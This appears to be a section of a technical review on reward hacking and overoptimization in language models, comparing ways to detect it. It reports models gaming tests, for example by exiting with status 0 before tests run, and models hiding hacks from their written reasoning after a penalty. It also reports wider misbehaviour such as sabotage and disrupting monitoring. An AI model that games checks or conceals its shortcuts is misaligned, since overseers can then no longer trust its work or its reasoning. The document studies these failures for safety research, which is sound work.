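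### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to catch *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well.

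The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google analyzed it later to estimate what such a penalty does. Over the course of training:

- the frequency of terms related to hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%;
- features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common;
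- the share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A model can avoid a penalty of this kind by attempting the task honestly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Suppose that passing a task earns 1 point and mentioning a shortcut loses half a point. A model that takes the shortcut openly gets 0.5, and one that takes it silently gets 1. An honest attempt also earns 1 if it succeeds, but it often fails on hard tasks, so training favors the silent shortcut.

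Before training, the reasoning was a good indicator. The model mentioned almost nine out of ten hacks, so a reader of its reasoning could in principle have caught most of them. To see what happened to that indicator, assume that the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, and start from 1,000 hacks:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
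| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

Counting only the mentioned hacks would have shown a 10% improvement, even though hacking grew by a quarter and silent hacking quadrupled. The frequency of suspicious words would have been even more misleading, since it fell to 39% of its initial level, which suggests about 390 hacks instead of 1,260. The two measures disagree because a model can use far fewer suspicious words and still mention most of its hacks at least once.

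In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a causal failure. The reasoning was informative because the model had not been rewarded for making it look clean. Once the reasoning was penalized, it changed for reasons that had little to do with hacking.

Google measured words and features of solutions. Treating these features as signs of hacking requires an assumption, though a reasonable one. Google attributed the change in wording to the penalty because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run from after it had removed the reasoning from the grader's view. This is much better support than OpenAI had for its explanation, although it is only one pair of runs. Google concluded only that pressure on the reasoning reduced the mentions, which is suitably narrow. The 26% increase in suspicious features might have occurred without the penalty, since models often hack more as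 training goes on.

Dragan and Popa present the accident as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic has made this mistake several times ("CoT" is chain of thought, the written reasoning). It warns that developers may then overlook misbehavior, or see it but take it for an honest error because the reasoning looks innocent. Later models could inherit the problem if their training starts with earlier models' reasoning. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's risk report relies little on written reasoning, which limits how far the mistakes undermine the report's claims.

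### Coding models that learn to pass the tests

Developers train coding models by rewarding them for writing programs that pass a set of automatic tests. The tests are the component here and a working program is the true objective, but a model can pass the tests without writing a working program. For example, many test systems count a program as successful if it exits with status code 0, so a program that exits with that code before any test has run may be marked correct. Like the answer verifiers that accepted a lone brace, the tests can be reliable for honest attempts but useless against such tricks.

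Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks and hacks the tests on 2 more, so 62 pass. After further training, it solves 50 and hacks the tests on 40, so 90 pass. The test score rises by 28 points, but the number of working programs falls by 10. Only a check independent of the tests, such as a search for known tricks or a human reading the code, can distinguish this from real progress.

Anthropic's November 2025 paper on reward hacking describes an experiment in which researchers counted successful hacks separately from reward. They trained a model on synthetic documents, which made it better at hacking, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training. They set the onset of hacking at the step where more than 2% of attempts were successful hacks. Hacks at that rate can raise the share of passed tests by at most two percentage points, so a chart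 of test success would hardly show when the hacking began.

The researchers also ran six evaluations of wider misbehavior, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Scores on all six got worse when the hacking began. In a comparison run on the same tasks, a penalty discouraged hacking, and the scores did not get worse. This penalty applied to the hacks themselves, unlike the accidental penalty at Google.

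The researchers measured the hack counts and evaluation scores, but they inferred that learning to hack caused the wider misbehavior. The comparison run supports this inference well. When the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but the wider misbehavior did not follow. So neither test success nor the rate of hacking is enough to predict how a model will behave elsewhere.

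The tasks came from production, but the researchers used an experimental model and helped it learn to hack. The paper is therefore evidence that Anthropic's tests were exploitable, but it does not estimate how often the company's commercial models exploited them. Because the researchers had chosen to teach hacking, they also had a better idea of what to look for than a developer facing an unknown exploit.

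*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment on programming-contest problems with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models consistently learned to exploit the tests. They also misbehaved more widely on some evaluations, particularly those in which a model could disrupt its monitoring or frame a colleague, but not reliably across models or runs. The finding that models exploit tests is therefore better supported than the finding that this makes them misbehave in general.

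The replication also bears on Google's accident, because models trained with a KL penalty learned to hack while their written reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem, even though nobody had penalized talk of hacking. This is probably because the penalty applies to every word the model writes, so a model incurs little penalty if it keeps its usual honest-sounding reasoning and changes only the few lines of code needed to earn the reward. This standard safeguard may therefore make written reasoning less useful for detecting hacking. However, the models showed less of the wider misbehavior with the penalty than without it, so removing it is not an obvious improvement.

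### Which failures become public

The GPT-4o case shows that a laboratory with extensive checks can still release an overoptimized model, in this case through ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The case also shows which checks missed the problem, which no experiment with small models could do. The evidence from Google and Anthropic is less direct because neither the small run nor the experimental model was a product.

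None of these reports allows an estimate of how common such failures are. OpenAI counted five major updates of GPT-4o up to May 2025. Even if that count includes the withdrawn update and the other four had no serious flaw, one failure in five is compatible with an underlying rate from 0.5% to 72%. The other four may have had flaws that nobody noticed.

Laboratories choose which failures to disclose, for different reasons. Users had seen the sycophantic answers, so OpenAI could hardly have avoided explaining them. Google's run never reached the public, and outsiders know of it only because Google later revisited it and published the result. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent failures that were conspicuous or that a laboratory could present as a lesson learned. They cannot include failures that both the checks and the users missed.

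Sometimes the right check does not exist yet. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for this ability came later. OpenAI, by contrast, had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update but had no evaluation for it.

The reports also do not show whether another metric would have prevented the failure. OpenAI has not published the withdrawn model's score on a sycophancy evaluation. Such an evaluation might have blocked the launch, or shown a small increase that looked acceptable beside the good A/B results. OpenAI could find out by running its new evaluation on the withdrawn version and the earlier updates, and checking whether the withdrawn version scores clearly worse than the others.

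## Diagnostics compared across the four fields

Four questions help compare the measurements that might replace a full optimization run: whether the measurement requires the true objective, whether its result carries over to another learner (for example, from best-of-n to PPO), how much optimization pressure it can withstand, and whether it still works once people use it to choose components.

| Diagnostic | Needs the true objective? | Carries over to another learner? | Up to what pressure? | Survives selection? |
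|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve of true score against pressure | Yes, for many optimized outputs | Fairly well, to light PPO | 5.9 nats in the main study | Hardly tested |
| Correlation of effects across many learners | Yes, for every learner in the validation | Only to similar learners | The range in the validation | Doubtful for new kinds of component |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | No | Yes, if the errors are independent | Until the learner finds a shared error | No |
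| Distance between reward functions | Yes, as a full reward function | Yes, in theory | Any, but poor coverage makes the limit useless | Only with broad coverage |
| Robustness certificate | Correct labels only | Yes, to every attacker | The certified distance | Yes |
| Check of reasons or mechanism | No, but it needs a trusted explanation | Unclear | Until the learner finds an unknown route | Often not |
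| Forecast of reward hacking | A hack detector or a list of known tricks | To similar training runs | The first successful exploit | One small test went well |

### Pressure curves

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) condenses curves like those of Gao and colleagues into one number per reward model. It uses mathematics problems, so the true objective is a correct answer.

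Two policies each wrote 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems, and 14 public reward models scored them. For each reward model, the researchers fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the true score, f, and to the proxy score, g. Their measure of overoptimization is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one:

γ = ∫ |f(d) − g(d)| dd / ∫ f(d) dd,

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and runs from 0 to its largest value. For n = 1,024 the divergence is 5.93 nats, so d ends at about 2.44. Suppose f(d) = d(1 − 0.3d) and g(d) = d(1 − 0.1d). The area under f is 1.52, the area between the curves is 0.96, and γ is 0.63. A γ of zero means that the curves coincide.

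γ measures a gap, which is not always a decline. In the model with independent normal noise and equal variances, the true gain is always half the proxy gain. If both scores are in the same units, γ is then 1, although harder selection never lowers quality. γ also depends on how the researcher puts the two scores on a common scale.

In the published scores, γ predicted the policy's accuracy after PPO with an r² (squared correlation) of 0.75 across ten reward models for the first policy and 0.82 across nine for the second. These samples are small, and the 95% interval for the first policy's correlation, r, runs from about 0.52 to 0.97. γ hardly depended on the policy, since its values for the two policies have a correlation of 0.96.

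Computing γ takes over 500,000 scores per reward model. Best-of-64 accuracy takes only 32,000 and did almost as well, with an r² of 0.72 with the PPO results for both policies. Ma and colleagues also found that best-of-16 and PPO ranked reward models almost identically. So best-of-n can predict which reward models will do well in reinforcement learning, at least when training is light.

Kim and colleagues' PPO runs were light, with a KL penalty and two passes through 30,000 problems. With the first policy, accuracy across reward models ranged from 26.0% to 30.2% after PPO, compared with 26.2% to 56.2% under best-of-64. Two reward models that gave 56.2% and 46.0% under best-of-64 both gave 29.4% after PPO. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, although comparisons on the same problems are more precise.

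This evidence doesn't show that best-of-n can forecast a collapse late in training. The policy took about 450 training iterations to learn to fool Huang and colleagues' verifier by answering with just a brace. If the untrained policy almost never writes such an answer, best-of-n will almost never select it.

### Benchmarks that agree with the curve

Kim and colleagues also tested 16 designs for a static benchmark to find a cheaper substitute for γ. These are some of the results for the first policy:

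| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Success means | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, written by a person | 1 from GPT-4 before preference training | Right order | 0.03 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from GPT-4 before preference training | Right order | 0.18 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from a randomly chosen model | Right order | 0.82 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 versions of one GPT-4o solution in different styles | Correct one beats all 3 | 0.21 |
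| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 from various models | Correct one beats all 9 | 0.94 |
| 3 from various models | 3 from various models | Every correct one beats every incorrect one | 0.94 |
| 3 from various models | 3 from various models | Share of the 9 pairs in the right order | 0.89 |

In the mathematics part of RewardBench, human solutions average 219 tokens, while GPT-4o's rewritten versions average 407. A reward model can therefore pass or fail based on length preference alone, without checking the mathematics. Collecting wrong answers from many models removes most of this length difference and tests the reward model on more kinds of error. Three versions of the same wrong answer that differ only in style are hardly more informative than one.

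The agreement is very high partly because the benchmark, γ and the PPO results all use the same 500 problems, so a reward model that happens to suit those problems looks good on all three. Kim and colleagues also applied the design with three correct and three incorrect answers to programming and safety, using best-of-16 and nine reward models. In both areas it predicted the outcome better than RewardBench and another benchmark, RM-Bench, but its r² for safety was not statistically significant.

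### How many policies a validation would need

To examine trial-level association for reward models, one would treat each reward model as a trial and plot its benchmark score against the true gain of the policy trained with it.

The usual approximation for a correlation's 95% interval gives the number of reward models, each with its own trained policy, that a benchmark would need to meet IQWiG's standard for a proven surrogate (a lower end of at least 0.85):

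| Observed correlation | Reward models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 15 |
| 0.92 | 38 |
| 0.90 | 86 |
| 0.87 | about 650 |

Frick and colleagues' correlation of 0.77 would not meet the standard no matter how many reward models were tested. Most experiments so far had fewer than 20 reward models, so they could meet the standard only with a nearly perfect correlation.

A validation with 86 small policies is feasible. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) report in *SimHack* that 325 training runs of models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters took about 9,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 86 runs would take about 2,400 GPU-hours. Measuring the true objective may require more resources. Frick and colleagues collected about 1,000 human votes per chatbot, so 86 policies would need roughly 87,000 votes.

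The 86 reward models must also be reasonably independent. Repeated runs with one reward model make its data point more precise but don't add another, and ten variants of one base model provide less evidence than ten unrelated models. A validation with PPO applies only to PPO, so using it for a new training algorithm is like using a surrogate endpoint for a new class of drugs. Only a validation that covers several algorithms can show how much the relationship varies between them. Once a benchmark is popular, developers will also build reward models to score well on it, and those may differ from the ones in the validation.

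### Ensembles and shared errors

Measuring disagreement among several models has the advantage of requiring no true scores. Using labels from a gold model, Coste and colleagues argued in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that training against a group of reward models effectively reduces reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human-labeled comparisons and found that ensembles did not prevent several real reward hacks.

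The source of the labels may explain part of the difference. Averaging reduces chance errors, as it does for dynamics models, but if annotators tend to prefer confident answers, every reward model in the ensemble learns that preference. *Helping or Herding?* also distinguishes *finetune ensembles*, whose members start from the same pretrained model, from *pretrain ensembles*, whose members are pretrained separately. A finetune ensemble reflects uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons, but not from the features the shared pretrained model learned.

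In the model with normal noise, shared errors limit the benefit of averaging reward models. If the true value and a single reward model's error each have variance 1, half of any proxy gain is real. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.2 and raises the real share to 1/1.2, or 83%. If half of the error variance is shared, averaging five models reduces the error variance only to 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and the real share is 62.5%. Even infinitely many models would raise it only to 67%.

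A cautious developer may use the lowest score in the ensemble or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Neither method helps when all members overrate an answer by the same amount, because their scores then agree. Harder optimization makes this worse, since the penalty steers the learner away from errors that only some members make and towards errors they all share.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve school mathematics problems, with the judgments of an ensemble of language models as its reward. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with longer training while the reward kept rising. The same had happened with a single evaluator. The trained model seems to have found answers that all the evaluators scored highly. Although high disagreement among evaluators is a useful warning, low disagreement is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially after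 a learner has trained against the ensemble.

### Distances between reward functions

A developer who knows the true reward function can compare a learned one with it directly, but very different reward values can lead to the same behavior. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change which policy is best, and neither does *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′. Φ is any function of the state, and γ is again the discount factor, unrelated to Kim and colleagues' measure. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state.

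Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first puts each reward R into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the states S and S′ and the action A are drawn at random. This removes any potential shaping. The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

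D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. The loss in true return from optimizing the learned reward perfectly, instead of the true one, is at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K is the largest factor by which either optimal policy visits a transition more often than the chosen set contains it, much like the ratio κ for learned simulators.

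This limit is often too loose to use. If the true reward is always +1 or −1, two policies can differ in return by at most 2/(1 − γ), so the limit is informative only if D is below 1/(8K). That requires a correlation above 0.97 with perfect coverage (K = 1) and above 0.9997 with K = 10. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, the optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. If that answer makes up a millionth of the test data, K is a million and the limit is useless in practice.

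As a ranking, the distance did better. Gleave and colleagues computed it for several rewards in a simulated maze and trained policies on each. Returns closer to zero are better:

| Reward used for training | Distance on random runs | Distance on expert runs | Distance on a mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *True reward* | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
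| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, first version | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, second version | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, the distance separated good from bad on every kind of data, and it also predicted returns in a maze with the wall moved. But Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to defeat the measure. Mirage equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Random and expert runs rarely or never reach that spot, so on those runs the distance rates Mirage better than any learned reward, yet policies trained on it do very badly. The flaw shows up on the mixture, which includes runs that get around the wall and then wander.

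The rewards learned from demonstrations also worked better for some learners than others. The policies that the method trained alongside the rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, while new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

EPIC's standard form mixes states at random, including pairs that could never follow each other. As *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out, this means evaluating a learned reward far from its training data, where its values are unreliable. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, therefore take the environment's actual transitions into account. Their family of distances d guarantees that if the learned reward ranks policy 2 at least as high as policy 1, then

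J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d,

where J is the true return and U a constant. EPIC has no guarantee of this form, because its limit scales with the size of the rewards, even if no policy can change the return by much. The researchers also proved a matching lower limit. For every pair of rewards, some pair of policies has a loss of at least L × (max J − min J) × d, with another constant L. Any other distance with both properties can differ from theirs only by constant factors.

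In 49,152 comparisons of random rewards in small artificial environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. The guarantee is harder to use when the distance has to be estimated. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate for a completely random reward was 1.38. The estimates ranked the two rewards correctly, but a limit calculated from 0.90 would have been meaningless.

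A particular learner may avoid the loss despite the lower limit. The angle between suitably standardized rewards is also a STARC distance. In the earlier example with two adjustable frequencies, two true rewards at the same angle from the proxy had opposite outcomes.

Robustness certificates for image classifiers assume much less. They require only correct labels and a limit on the attacker's changes, with no coverage factor K. Choosing the defense with the highest certified accuracy doesn't invalidate the proofs, although the certified share of new images may be slightly lower. No comparable proof exists for a chatbot's reward model, partly because nobody can write down the true reward for every possible answer. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, therefore recommends reward distances when true rewards are available, which in practice mostly means artificial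 tasks. For example, *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) used EPIC to show that further training brought image-based reward models closer to known rewards.

### Reasons and mechanisms

Another approach is to check why a component gives the right answer. Lai and colleagues' fidelity score applies this check to a reward model's written reasons, and a causal diagram applies it to a surrogate endpoint. In security, signs of obfuscated gradients show that a defense passed its test by hindering the attack. All three checks can reveal a problem before anyone measures the true objective in closed-loop use.

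Mechanistic checks are more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. A false reason or a missing causal link shows that something is wrong, but a plausible mechanism does not exclude effects through other causal routes, as the trials of arrhythmia drugs and torcetrapib showed.

Selection can also easily make a model's written reasons less reliable. Google's accidental penalty made its model mention fewer of its hacks. Even without such a penalty, early hacks may not show up in the written reasons. EleutherAI, a research group, fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on programming exploits and found that, at an early stage, 35 of 56 successful exploits came with reasoning that contained no exploit-related words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The exploits looked accidental at first and deliberate later.

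Two recent papers look inside the model instead. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studies what a model learns from a proxy before hacking becomes visible, including the ability to predict which answers the proxy will accept. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy to search a fixed reward model for flaws and an auditor that uses the reward model's internal state to recognize answers exploiting those flaws. As with an adaptive attack on a classifier, the policy's failure to find a flaw does not show that the reward model has none.

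### Forecasting reward hacking before training

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation for why no policy exploited some of the easily fooled verifiers in Huang and colleagues' experiment. A trick pays off only if the policy tries it and the judge accepts it, so they define a trick's *exposure* as

number of answers per training step × share of answers that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts.

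Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step, using trick A in 1% of them and trick B in 4%. The judge accepts 90% of the answers that use A and 60% of those that use B. On average, A earns about 2.3 rewards per step and B about 6.1, so the policy should exploit B first, even though A is more likely to fool the judge each time it is used.

The researchers tested this with 14 known tricks, seven judges and a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. The policy used the tricks only 19 times in 174,760 answers, too rarely for any to catch on, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data in varying amounts. They then trained it with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same problem. Exploitation occurred in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It also had the highest acceptance rate in 6 of those runs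 and the highest rate of use in 2.

The judge's ordinary accuracy did not predict which tricks policies would exploit. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure rated an exploited trick above an unexploited one 97% of the time, the acceptance rate did so 94% of the time, and accuracy 38%, where guessing would give 50%. The fine-tuned verifier from Huang and colleagues' experiment was more accurate than the model it came from (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original.

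The forecast was also correct in most of the runs for which Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions in advance. With only two tricks in the fine-tuning data, exposure correctly predicted the first winner in all six runs. In four other runs, they blocked one trick, as a developer might after an audit, and exposure correctly predicted the winner in three.

Exposure predicts behavior only up to the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two tricks, the policy later switched to the other trick, which the judge accepted more often. Training had changed how often the policy used each trick. Blocking the trick that would otherwise have dominated only delayed exploitation by 10 or 20 steps, so repairing the flaw with the highest exposure doesn't make a judge safe. All exploitation occurred on hard problems, where few honest answers earn a reward. An accepted trick therefore stands out from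 the rest of its group, and GRPO reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly as on easy problems. The method also covers only tricks that somebody has already listed.

Deng and colleagues forecast when hacking will become dominant, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of a coding model's attempts are hacks. The initial rate of hacking was not enough to predict that step, and some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also affected the timing.

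They therefore built a simulator of the training process. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other result. At each step it draws a batch of results and updates the probabilities for all problems, because rewarding a hack on one problem can encourage hacking on others. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to forecast when hacking would begin in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight unseen training recipes. The median error was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset was 0.85. Predicting further runs of each recipe from five real runs was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies a lot by chance.

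The researchers also tested their diagnostic under selection, which few others do. They used the simulator to pick four problem orderings from a set they had designed to delay hacking. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four ordinary ones. The rank correlation across all eight was 0.79, only slightly lower than before, but with so few orderings the interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.96. Picking from a set of hand-made designs is also far weaker selection than an automatic search would be. The simulator needs training runs with hacks that a detector can recognize, so it cannot forecast a kind of hacking that the detector misses.

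EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a model would exploit a flaw when such exploits were still too rare to observe. Its researchers started the model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text on its own. Early in training, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low, but their trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the exploit types that later became common from those that did not. The test was easy, with 16 cases, most of which only required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. None of the models were trained with reinforcement learning.

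### When the diagnostic becomes the target

A developer who picks the benchmark that agrees best with γ is also selecting on an imperfect measure. Kim and colleagues noticed that their design with the highest agreement, 0.94, had an r² of 0.74 with the PPO results, while a design with an agreement of 0.89 predicted those results better, with an r² above 0.83.

The two designs use the same three correct and three incorrect solutions per problem. The design closer to γ counts a problem as a failure if any of the nine pairs is in the wrong order, while the other design measures the share of pairs in the right order. Kim and colleagues suggest that strict ranking suits best-of-n, from which they computed γ, because best-of-n keeps only the top answer. PPO learns from all the answers and can tolerate an occasional wrong order. Tuning a benchmark to match γ may therefore tune it to best-of-n and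 make it less suitable for PPO.

The evidence for this is thin. The comparison rests on ten trained policies, and a standard test for the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.3. With the second policy, the published scores give 0.79 and 0.82, a much smaller gap in the same direction. The 0.83 is among the best of 16 results, so it probably overstates how well that design would predict new PPO runs. Kim and colleagues recommend using γ to check a benchmark, not as the goal in designing one. The same caution applies to the PPO results, and a developer who uses them to choose a benchmark needs to test that choice on other reward models and training runs.
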